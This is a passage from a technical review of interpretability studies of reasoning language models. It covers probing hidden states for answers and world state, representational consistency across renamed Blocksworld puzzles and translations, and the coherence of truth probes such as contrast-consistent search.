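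The trace may also state the answer, in which case a probe can succeed just by detecting that sentence. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), for example, the final answer became readable gradually from layer to layer in transformers trained without traces, but was readable at every depth in those trained with traces once the trace was in the context. A probe given only the words of the trace would show how much of this increase in readability comes from the text.

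Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a related problem. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and used a probe to read its hidden state just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probe identified that candidate in 96.6% of cases, against 23.4% by chance. A second probe identified the final answer in only 22.1%, against 18.6% by chance, even though the model went on to solve all these puzzles. In the model's conclusion, the final answer could be read from the hidden state in 18.2% of cases sixteen tokens before the model wrote it and in 85.7% one token before. Rising probe accuracy can therefore mean that the model is about to write the answer rather than that it has settled on one.

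In Qwen3-8B with thinking on, however, Han and colleagues could read the final answer much better than the next candidate when the model answered exam questions on academic subjects. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The probes by Zhang and colleagues are probably less likely to pick up an upcoming candidate, because their query comes after the trace, when the model isn't about to name one. The last candidate discussed in the trace could still influence them.

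### What these probes leave out

Zhang and colleagues measured whether a model's hidden states contain the answer to one question. A model could get that answer from a cue and represent nothing else about the situation. It could also represent most of a puzzle correctly and still miss the one deduction needed to answer the question.

Another concern is that the trained embeddings change the network's input, much as a well-chosen prompt does. A high score therefore shows that a model can produce the answer when suitably cued, but it may not do so when it reads an ordinary question. If reasoning training mainly made models better at producing the answer without a cue, training separate embeddings for each model could hide that improvement.

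Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that the probe is too small to learn the tasks on its own. If the labels were random and the probe could store P bits, its expected accuracy on N training examples would be at most:

1/2 + √( (ln 2 / 2) × P / N )

For 20,000 puzzles, this rules out perfect accuracy only if P is below about 14,400 bits. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, each hidden state has 3,584 numbers, so the classifier and three markers alone have about 18,000 adjustable numbers. If each holds even one bit, the formula allows 100% accuracy. The argument is therefore of little use for a probe of this size, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one on random labels to check. The random network and the held-out test problems are better safeguards than this argument.

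They also read only the final layer, which has to encode the next token. Othello-GPT used the board in its middle layers, so they could have missed an improvement there. They ran short of memory, so they cut each text after 5,120 tokens, although the models could use 32,768 to write their answers. Some of the "final" readings of reasoning models therefore come from the middle of a trace, perhaps while the model was still checking a wrong answer.

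A probe can't establish that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests for this use by copying hidden states from a trace into a run where the model answers directly. On average, 17% of the copied states led Llama-3.1-8B to the right answer, and 28% did so for Qwen2.5-7B. Some hidden states in a trace therefore carry information that the model can use without the text, though most don't carry enough to produce the right answer.

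### Predicting success is a different task

Some probes predict whether a model will get a problem right, which requires much less than knowing the answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three sets of mathematical problems. They balanced the data so that each model succeeded on half the problems. Before the models wrote anything, the probes predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy.

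Much of this came from the wording of the question, which can look hard even to a reader who has no idea of the answer. BERT, an older language model that saw only the text, reached 53.5% to 69.1%. Using the hidden states instead added 1.6 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and the problems.

Using hidden states from later in the trace didn't always improve predictions. For Llama, prediction accuracy on algebra problems rose from 60% before the trace to 69.4% at the end, but on olympiad problems it went from 76.4% to 75.9%. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the model may do some of the calculation early, but their stopping test gives little support for this. When they interrupted Llama after 30% of its trace on 100 olympiad problems and asked for an answer, only 21 answers matched those it gave after finishing. The early hidden states seem to carry much more information about the chance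 of success than about the solution. Neither model is a reasoning model, and traces stopped at 512 tokens, so these figures may not carry over to long traces.

### Probes of world state in planning models

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) comes closer to testing a world model. The researchers trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to write plans in Blocksworld, where an arm stacks blocks into a required pile, and Logistics, where an airplane carries packages between locations. After each action, a program can list every fact about the state, such as whether block 1 is on block 2, and every action the rules allow next.

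Some copies of the model learned from plans that contained only actions. Others learned from plans with the full state written out after every action, which resembles a reasoning trace that keeps track of the board.

To probe the models, Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step and appended every possible next action in turn, valid or invalid. They averaged the hidden states over the action's tokens and trained a linear probe to tell whether the action was valid. Over 90% of the actions were often invalid, so a probe could score 90% by always answering "invalid". They therefore used the F1 score, where precision is the share of actions marked valid that really are valid, and recall is the share of valid actions that the probe finds:

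F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probes for whether an action is valid reached an F1 of about 1.0 from the middle layers onwards, compared with 0 for a probe that never marks an action as valid. Scores did not differ significantly between models trained with and without written states, but both were almost perfect, which left little room for a difference on this property.

Results for facts about the state were more mixed, and Emami and colleagues report them only for models trained without written states. Probes could tell perfectly whether the arm was empty, but they were poor at identifying which block was on which. Facts involving two varying objects were generally harder to read, perhaps partly because they are rarely true, which left the probe with few positive examples. A model can apparently encode whether a move is legal even when probes can't read the whole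 arrangement that makes it legal.

The models' output probabilities often did not match the probes' results. The table shows the share of test plans in which a model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one.

| Training plans | Blocksworld, actions only | Blocksworld, written states | Logistics, actions only | Logistics, written states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 80% | 83% | 82% | 79% |
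| Random actions without returning to earlier states | 36% | 20% | 33% | 27% |
| Plans from a solver | 9% | 19% | 4% | 4% |

Models trained on a solver's plans encoded almost perfectly which actions were valid, but rarely ranked the valid actions first. This may be because a solver's plans leave out the many legal moves that don't help reach the goal, so learning to imitate the plans doesn't train a model to give those moves high probability.

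The same thing happened with larger problems. Models trained on random actions with 3 to 5 blocks reached none of the goals with 6 to 10 blocks, although the probes still separated valid actions from invalid ones. Emami and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so it is unclear whether the models use this information when they plan.

They also report probes only for the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how much of the state Gemma could represent before fine-tuning. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) suggests that Gemma may have been able to represent a good deal of it. The paper describes probes on BAGEL, a model for text and images, as it reasoned about mazes with all coordinates masked. The probes could predict the position in the maze from the pretrained model's hidden states, before any fine-tuning on this kind of reasoning.

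The planning models learned to plan only by imitating example plans. Zhang and colleagues probed a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, but only for its answers. ZebraPuzzle would be a good place to combine the two approaches. An experimenter could train one probe for each pairing of a person with a house, apply them all to Qwen2.5-Math, R1Distill and SimpleRL before the reasoning trace begins, and compare how much of the grid each model gets right. The probes would also show how often a model places one person in two houses, which can't be seen from a score for single answers.

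## Checking that equivalent descriptions get the same representation

To test representational consistency, the experimenter describes one situation in several ways and checks whether the model represents it the same way each time, and differently from other situations. The experimenter only has to know which parts of the descriptions correspond, whereas probing for every fact in a puzzle requires the true state of every problem as a label.

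### The procedure

1. Write each problem in several equivalent forms. One can rename the objects and actions, reorder the clues, paraphrase the sentences or translate the text, as long as the solution stays the same apart from its wording.
2. Choose the concepts to compare, such as the actions "pick up" and "stack", and find the tokens that refer to them in each form. The tokens should come after the text that defines the concept, because a hidden state can only contain information from what the model has already read.
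3. Average the hidden states over those tokens, layer by layer, to get one vector for each concept in each form.
4. Compare vectors from different forms by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
5. Calculate the gap:

gap = average similarity of the same concept − average similarity of different concepts

A toy example uses vectors with only two numbers. Under naming 1, pick-up is (1, 0) and stack is (0, 1). Under naming 2, pick-up is (0.8, 0.6) and stack is (−0.6, 0.8). Each action has a similarity of 0.8 with itself across the two namings. Pick-up under naming 1 has a similarity of −0.6 with stack under naming 2, and stack under naming 1 has a similarity of 0.6 with pick-up under naming 2, so the average similarity between different actions is 0. The gap between the same-action and different-action averages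 is 0.8. A model that gave both actions the same vector under both namings would score 1 on both averages, so its gap would be 0.

### Why raw similarity misleads

Hidden states in real models share a large common component, which makes almost any two of them look alike. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this by averaging the vectors of each token type and comparing those averages with their common centre. In the last layer of GPT-2, the distance from a typical token type's average to the centre was only 0.3 times the distance from the centre to zero. If different tokens' deviations from the centre are unrelated, two arbitrary tokens in that layer have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2, the ratio was 0.6 to 0.7.

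Appending 10 as a third number to all four vectors in the toy case has the same effect. Similarity rises to 0.998 for the same action and 0.990 for different actions, and the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.008, although the model distinguishes the actions as well as before. A high similarity therefore means little without a baseline. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a word whose vectors in different contexts have a similarity of 0.95. If the average similarity between random words is 0.99, the word's own vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words.

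The usual remedy is to centre the vectors. Within each form, one subtracts the average over all the concepts:

centred vector of a = vector of a − average vector of all concepts in that form

Centring removes the common component, and also whatever a particular form adds to every concept, such as an association with gardening when all the new names come from gardening. It isn't always enough, because a few "rogue" dimensions with extreme values can dominate cosine similarity, as *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found. Putting every dimension on the same scale helps, as do rank-based measures, which *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found to beat cosine on models whose vectors point in similar directions.

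Centring also changes what the gap means. The centred vectors in each form add up to zero, so if they are equally long, a positive similarity between a concept's two forms makes its average similarity to the other concepts negative. With two concepts, as in the toy case, the averages become 0.8 and −0.8, and the gap doubles to 1.6. With four concepts, a same-concept similarity of 0.9 means an average of −0.3 between different concepts. Gaps from studies with different numbers of concepts therefore aren't comparable, and a negative similarity between different concepts isn't separate evidence that the model distinguishes them. *IsoScore* (2021) makes a related point about random pairs of words, whose average similarity drops to near zero after centring however the vectors are spread. An experimenter can avoid these problems by subtracting the average of a larger set of words from the same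 texts and then comparing only the concepts of interest.

### Comparing whole sets of concepts

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the relations between concepts instead of the vectors themselves. For each form, one lists the distances between all pairs of concepts, then checks whether the two lists rank the pairs in the same order. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), a study of 81 languages, centres its vectors within each language and defines the dissimilarity of two languages as:

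d = 1 − rank correlation between their two lists of distances

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) uses another version, which compares the model's similarity table with tables of zeros and ones. One table has a 1 wherever two prompts share a concept, another has a 1 wherever they share a language, and so on. The closest match shows whether the hidden states reflect the meaning or the wording.

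This analysis can find two forms identical even when their vectors differ, so consistent relations between concepts don't guarantee that later layers can use both representations in the same way. In the toy case, naming 2 is naming 1 rotated by about 37 degrees. If the rotation were 90 degrees, each action's vectors under the two namings would have a similarity of 0, but the distances between actions would be unchanged. Later layers that had learned to detect "pick up" along one direction would then miss it under the other naming.

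The result also depends on which vectors are compared. In *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-0.6B processed the same deductions about different topics and in different languages. Its hidden states grouped mainly by topic and language, but the changes in those states from one step to the next grouped by the logic of the deduction. Comparing only the states would have missed this shared logical structure.

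### Words that take on a new meaning in context

Renaming tests whether a model can give a familiar word a new role. Ordinary language models can do this to some extent. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B the words visited on a random walk across it. They averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens. After enough steps, the averages were arranged like the grid, with neighbouring words having similar vectors.

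To measure this, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word. Low energy alone is weak evidence, because the energy would be zero if all words had the same vector. Park, Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with standardised vectors and got similar but noisier results.

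Representations can keep a word's old meaning alongside a new one. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the two directions with the most variation still showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. A similarity measure dominated by the first two directions could miss the new order entirely.

A model may also form the new representation and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families similar walks, followed by examples of a rule such as "answer with the word two squares further down". The hidden states reflected the grid, but the models applied the rule correctly only about 40% of the time on a 4×4 grid and did worse on most other layouts. When the prompt listed each word's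 coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could follow the rule. The hidden states for the same words reflected the grid less clearly when the words appeared in the examples than when they appeared in the walk.

Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. However, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes when given the coordinates. Outsiders can't read these models' hidden states, so it's unclear whether the models failed to form the representation or failed to use it.

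### Mystery Blocksworld

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind on a reasoning model in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They used Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the block-stacking puzzle that Emami and colleagues used for their planning models. An early version of the disguise appears in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block on top of another "craves" it. The rules stay the same, so a solver must work out what each word does from the listed conditions and effects.

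Kharlapenko and colleagues took 300 puzzles with four blocks and wrote each in 15 such namings. The table shows accuracy on the plain version and on the first naming for the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and three models built on it.

| Model | Plain puzzles | Renamed puzzles | Average tokens on renamed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21% | 0% | 1,390 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% | 1,479 |
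| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% | 8,500 |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% | 16,186 |

Reasoning training helps, but QwQ-32B still lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on the renamed puzzles. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 18% of them, more than twice as many as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

Later reasoning models lose much less performance when the names in a task are disguised. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every name in 360 much harder planning tasks with random strings. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 solved tasks to 93 and GPT-5 from 205 to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231. Gemini often recognised the disguised Blocksworld from its structure, so some of that result may reflect memory of similar tasks. But in the four domains it never recognised, it lost only 7 of 141 tasks. It also wrote substantially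 longer reasoning traces for the disguised tasks, which suggests that it used more written reasoning to reach the same answers.

### How the representations converge

Kharlapenko and colleagues extracted a vector from QwQ-32B for each action and each predicate (a fact such as "the hand is empty") every 200 tokens along the trace. At each point, they found every mention of the word in the previous 100 or so tokens and averaged the hidden states of the mention and the token before it across many traces. They then centred the vectors within each naming. They left out one naming made of random strings because the model recognised the problem as Blocksworld and solved it in only about 2,000 tokens.

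As the model reasoned, its vectors for the same action under different names became more alike. The similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stopped examining single actions and began to chain them into plans. In the middle and upper layers, "attack" and its counterparts in other namings formed one cluster, and "succumb" and its counterparts formed another, regardless of what the words had meant before.

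The vectors also changed over the course of a trace when the puzzle used ordinary words. Early in a plain Blocksworld trace, the action vectors had almost no similarity to the average vectors from the disguised puzzles, but the similarity rose substantially as the trace continued. QwQ-32B seems to build a task-specific representation even when the usual meaning of "pick up" would be enough.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the representations of different actions became less similar to each other, and they interpret this as the model actively distinguishing the actions. Much of this trend follows from centring the representations, which makes the average similarity between actions fall as similarity within each action rises.

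Grammar could explain part of the convergence. In the disguised rules, "overcome" and "feast" each take two blocks, while "attack" and "succumb" take one. A model that tracked only how many blocks follow each word would separate these pairs in every naming. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that "stack" and "unstack" were closer to each other than to the other two actions, as both grammar and meaning would predict. Grammar alone could not separate "attack" from "succumb", but the words around them in a plan might. A good control would keep every sentence pattern and exchange the rules of two actions, whose vectors would then swap places if they followed the rules.

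### The base model converges too

In the comparison most relevant to reasoning training, Kharlapenko and colleagues fed QwQ-32B's traces to its base model and extracted the vectors in the same way. The base model had solved none of the renamed puzzles on its own, but its vectors converged across namings almost as well as QwQ-32B's, only slightly more slowly. They also became about as similar to the vectors from plain Blocksworld as QwQ-32B's did. The delay may be only because QwQ-32B's long traces are unusual text for the base model.

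In this domain, then, reasoning training did little to improve the model's ability to form a consistent representation from a given text, which pretraining had already produced. QwQ-32B adds the text itself, writing thousands of tokens in which it examines each action until its role becomes clear. Kharlapenko and colleagues reach the same conclusion, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a non-reasoning model's hidden states improve when it reads a reasoning model's trace.

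R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct and a Llama model from Nvidia's Nemotron series also developed shared representations across namings. The base version of Seed-OSS did too, again a little more slowly. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved only 8% of the puzzles under the first naming even though its vectors converged, so consistent representations of the actions are evidently not enough for successful planning.

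The result is limited as evidence about the weights because both models read the trace, so it provides little evidence about the no-trace condition. QwQ-32B might represent the actions better than its base model right after reading the rules, and the trace might then bring both models to the same level. Extracting the vectors from the end of the prompt would test this. The experimenter could end the prompt with a fixed list that names each action once, so that every form has comparable tokens.

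The other limit is the choice of concepts. The vectors are averaged over many traces and puzzles, so they show how the model represents "attack" in general, but not whether it tracks which block is on which at a given moment. Two models could represent the concept of stacking identically and still differ greatly in how well they track the stacks. A test of the full world model would also compare the hidden states for the same arrangement of blocks when it is reached by different moves and described under different names.

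### Whether the model uses the converged representations

A representation can be consistent without having much influence on the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) shows this for attention heads. The heads with the largest causal effect on a model's answers encoded question format more strongly than the heads whose output best followed the underlying concept. In Llama 3.1 70B, the output of the causally important heads had an average similarity of 0.90 across prompts in the same format. Kharlapenko and colleagues intervened in three ways to test whether QwQ-32B uses its converged vectors.

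**Adding refined vectors early.** They took vectors from about 7,000 tokens into successful traces and mixed them into new traces between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, wherever the matching word appeared:

new h = ⅔ h + ⅓ v

They then scaled the result back to the length of the original hidden state. Some vectors v came from the same naming, and others were averages across all namings. If the vectors encode what the actions do, supplying them early should save the model some work.

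The average gains across 14 namings, with about 100 puzzles each, were small. The table gives these averages in percentage points, with one-tailed p-values in brackets.

| Layer | Vectors from the same naming | Vectors averaged across namings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 (0.042) | +1.79 (0.044) |
| 30 | +0.64 (0.313) | +1.36 (0.139) |
| 40 | +0.57 (0.274) | +1.43 (0.021) |
| 50 | +0.36 (0.365) | +0.93 (0.075) |

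All eight averages are positive, and the averaged vectors did better than those from the same naming in every layer, as one would expect if averaging kept the meaning and removed the associations of particular words. Random vectors in layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.36 points. But a gain of 1.79 points is fewer than two extra puzzles in a hundred, and none of the results would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests. All eight are also compared with the same baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, every gain would look larger than it is. The paper's summary mentions a much larger gain, from 33% to about 43%, which comes from the first naming and whichever of the four layers worked best.

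Random vectors, used as a control, also raised accuracy in roughly the first ten layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that noise helps there by disrupting the everyday meaning of words like "attack". In a smaller control experiment, they gave each action another action's vector. That lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors carry meaning, but from layer 30 upwards it helped about as much as the right vectors did. The gain in layer 40 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the meaning of the vectors. The gain in layer 20 is stronger evidence, though its p-values are only just below 0.05.

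**Replacing the word's own representation.** In the next experiment, which they call symbolic patching, they overwrote the hidden states of all action and predicate words between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. Each replacement was a common average plus the concept's naming-independent vector multiplied by 10 or 20. As a control, they assigned the same replacements to the wrong concepts. Correct replacements led to higher accuracy than the mismatched ones with both multipliers, so the model can work to some extent with a representation that contains no trace of the original word. However, it also kept reasonable accuracy when every action had the same vector, so it must be able to recover much of what it needs from elsewhere, presumably the surrounding words and the earlier text.

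**Removing the representation.** Finally, they subtracted each action's centred vector from the hidden states between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. As a control, they subtracted the vectors of the wrong actions instead. Subtracting the right vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points more than the control in layers 10 to 30 (standard error 1.06), and by 2.3 points more in layers 10 to 20 (standard error 0.99). This is the most reliable of the three results because the control disturbs the model in the same way and changes only which vector is matched with which word.

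A difference of 2.9 points isn't negligible, given that QwQ-32B solved about 25% of the puzzles on average across the 14 namings. The intervention also covered only 2,000 tokens of traces that often run to 15,000 or more, and the model may have rebuilt the representation afterwards. The converged vectors probably contribute to the solution, but these experiments don't show that they explain much of the difference between 35% and 0%. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried to steer the base model with vectors from the reasoning model, but saw no noticeable improvement because the base model broke down over such long texts.

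### The same rules under different names

If QwQ-32B's internal model of the puzzle were independent of the words, its accuracy should be about the same whatever the actions are called. It solved 5% of the puzzles when the actions were "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", and 47% when they were "illuminate", "silence", "distill" and "divest". It also solved 5% with "open", "close", "connect" and "disconnect", and 29% with nonsense words. Words that belong together in another domain seem to be the hardest to separate from their usual meanings.

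The vectors therefore converge on average, while the answers remain highly sensitive to wording. Convergence may be slower or less complete for gardening words, which the average would hide. Old meanings may also persist in other directions, as they did for the days of the week, and interfere with planning even after the new meaning has formed. Correlating accuracy with the degree of convergence across namings would help decide between these explanations. A strong correlation would also be better evidence that convergence matters than the small steering effects.

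All of this evidence comes from one puzzle, Blocksworld, which has four actions, and the intervention results come from one model. Blocksworld is convenient because it has few concepts and they are exactly defined. In open-ended mathematics or everyday reasoning, an experimenter would first have to decide which concepts should match.

### Paraphrases and translations

Evidence on ordinary paraphrases is more limited. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) used five phrasings to ask Llama-3.2-3B, a non-reasoning model, to count a repeated word. The right answer was 10. Just before one of the last layers, the number that could be read most easily from the hidden state was 10 for two phrasings and 8 for the other three. The model gave different answers to the two phrasings where its hidden state had the right number, and one of those answers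 was 14. Running the same five phrasings on a matched pair of reasoning and non-reasoning models would take little compute, and would show whether reasoning training makes the internal counts more consistent, or the answers that follow from the same count.

Translation has received more attention. Models tend to represent the same sentence similarly in different languages, but this alone doesn't show that a model has had reasoning training. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that representations of translated sentences can be aligned across models trained separately, each on a single language.

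Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in 11 languages. They had the models reason in each language, then cut the reasoning traces at various points and compared the last hidden state with its English counterpart. States in languages with plentiful training text, such as German and Chinese, were closer to English than those in Swahili or Telugu. For German, the states were nearly as close to English on problems the model got wrong as on those it got right. That could mean the model goes wrong in the same way in both languages, or that the similarity mostly reflects features all mathematics problems share. Comparing German and English states from different problems would separate these explanations. The researchers also compared an instruction-tuned model with one trained from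 the same base by reinforcement learning, but they compared only the answers the models gave after part of a trace, not their hidden states.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled no-trace test in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*. They trained several copies of SmolLM3-3B with the same reinforcement learning method but different mixtures of languages. They then gave each copy cybersecurity questions in English and Korean and compared its centred hidden states for the two languages at the marker that opens the reasoning trace. In every copy, these states were most similar in the middle layers. The similarity was highest in the copy trained on questions that each mixed English and Korean. Training on separate questions in both languages did not have the same effect.

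Reinforcement learning can therefore make representations more consistent before the trace begins, at least across two languages in a small model. But all the copies had similar rewards for right answers, and their consistency still depended on the form of the questions. This suggests that rewarding right answers isn't enough to make representations consistent, and that a model learns to treat two descriptions as equivalent when its training problems require it to connect them. SmolLM3-3B could already reason before this training, so the comparison doesn't show what reasoning training adds to a non-reasoning model.

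### Similarity to the base model

Some studies measure how similar a model's representations are before and after training, which is different from whether it represents equivalent descriptions the same way. *RL's Razor* (2025) measured how far trained models agree with their base model on which inputs are neighbours in their representations, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and models fine-tuned to similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning largely preserved the directions that represent concepts such as stereotypes, while supervised fine-tuning shifted several of them and made some harder to separate.

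A model that resembles its base model this closely has probably kept both the consistent and the inconsistent representations of the base model, which can be an advantage. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning in one language transferred their mathematical skill to other languages better when their hidden states had moved less from the base model's. The benefit seems to come from the multilingual structure built during pretraining. If reinforcement learning had improved transfer by repairing inconsistent representations, the hidden states of the models that transferred best would probably have moved further, although this movement is a coarse measure.

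## Checking that internal judgements of truth fit together

A model can represent each concept consistently and still represent a situation incoherently. For example, QwQ-32B could represent "stack" the same way under every name and still represent both "the red block is on the table" and "the red block is not on the table" as probably true. To look for such contradictions, an experimenter reads a probability of truth for each statement from the model's hidden states, then checks whether the probabilities are logically consistent.

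### From a hidden state to a probability

The experimenter gives the model a statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and records the hidden state h at its last token. A truth probe is usually a linear probe with only two labels, true and false, so it needs to compute only one probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ is the two-label version of softmax. The vector w is the truth direction, and the further h lies along it, the higher p is. Logistic regression finds w and b from statements with known truth values. Mass-mean probing, a simpler method, sets w to the average hidden state of true statements minus that of false ones.

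*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked that such probes don't create the distinction themselves. On statements about animals, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 1.0, meaning every true statement scored higher than every false one. On the same network with random weights, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58.

### Rules the probabilities should obey

| Rule | Condition | Example of a violation | Size |
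|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.8 for A, 0.5 for not A | 0.3 |
| Conjunction | p(A and B) is at most the smaller of p(A) and p(B) | 0.6 for both together, 0.9 and 0.5 for the parts | 0.1 |
| Implication | if A implies C, p(C) is at least p(A) | 0.7 for "Ben has three cats", 0.55 for "Ben has at least two cats" | 0.15 |
| Rewording | two statements with the same meaning get the same p | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 |

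In the first example, the two probabilities add up to 1.3, an excess of 0.3. At least one of them must be too high, but the rule doesn't show which.

The rules apply even though the model processes each statement in a separate prompt. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the conjunction rule still applies to someone's answers if you ask about rain in one conversation and about rain and cold in another. A violation can occur because the model's beliefs are incoherent or because the probe measures them badly.

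An uninformative probe can also pass, since one that gives every statement 0.5 obeys all four rules. Some ways of calculating p also hide violations. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, combine the two readings into ½(1 + p(A) − p(not A)), which is reasonable for their purpose. But a test of coherence needs the separate readings, because in the example above this formula gives 0.65 for the claim and 0.35 for its negation, which removes the excess of 0.3.

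*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a more basic objection to holding language models to such rules. People aim to represent one coherent world, but models learn from text that contradicts itself, and their output probabilities concern the next token rather than the truth of a proposition. Even if models don't have to be coherent, the rules can still be used to measure how coherent they are. If reasoning training pushes a model towards a single picture of the world, its violations of the rules should shrink.

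### When a truth direction counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The probabilities should be accurate, meaning mostly right where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs well. Accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth in any usable dataset. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, even if the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

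Coherence requires following the rules in the table. It also requires the same probe to work on compound statements. If the probe works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author", it should also work on the two joined by "and". A tester can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for even and odd should still add up to 1.

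Uniformity means that one method of reading truth works across subjects. This standard is partly practical, because if a model tracked truth differently in every domain, nobody could read its beliefs in a new domain.

Use means that the representation helps determine the model's output. Suppose an experimenter pushes the hidden state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false". A model that uses this belief might then recommend a $75 record player over a $50 one because it treats $75 as the lower price.

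Accuracy and use are reasonable demands on any representation, including the board inside Othello-GPT. Coherence and uniformity are additional demands on beliefs.

### Finding a truth direction from the negation rule

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a truth direction without being told which statements are true. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022):

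1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the hidden state for each version.
2. Remove the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there.
3. Train a probe on all N pairs to minimise the following loss, where p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities for the two versions:

L = (1/N) Σ [ (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² ]

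The first term penalises violations of the negation rule. The second rules out the empty solution in which every probability is 0.5. A pair with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 adds 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 to the loss, a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 adds 0.25, and a pair with 0.95 and 0.05 adds only 0.0025. Swapping 0.95 and 0.05 leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true".

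Many features other than truth could behave this way, although the method assumes that few do. For any property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, one can define a feature that is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two values always add up to 1 and are never uncertain, so the feature's loss is zero. According to Schouten and colleagues, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss. A defender could reply that a linear probe finds only features that the model encodes along a line, which excludes most arbitrary ones. However, the same paper reports experiments in which such methods failed to find knowledge when truth wasn't the most prominent feature. Herrmann and Levinstein add that "most Westerners believe this" obeys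 much the same rules as truth.

Later work has tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different normalisation to stop the probe from picking up other prominent features. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) extends the loss from pairs to sets of related statements, each worded in several ways, so fewer irrelevant features should satisfy it.

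CCS trains its probe to obey the negation rule, so a low negation error partly results from that training. A fair comparison of models would use rules that the probe wasn't trained on, such as implication.

### How stable truth directions are

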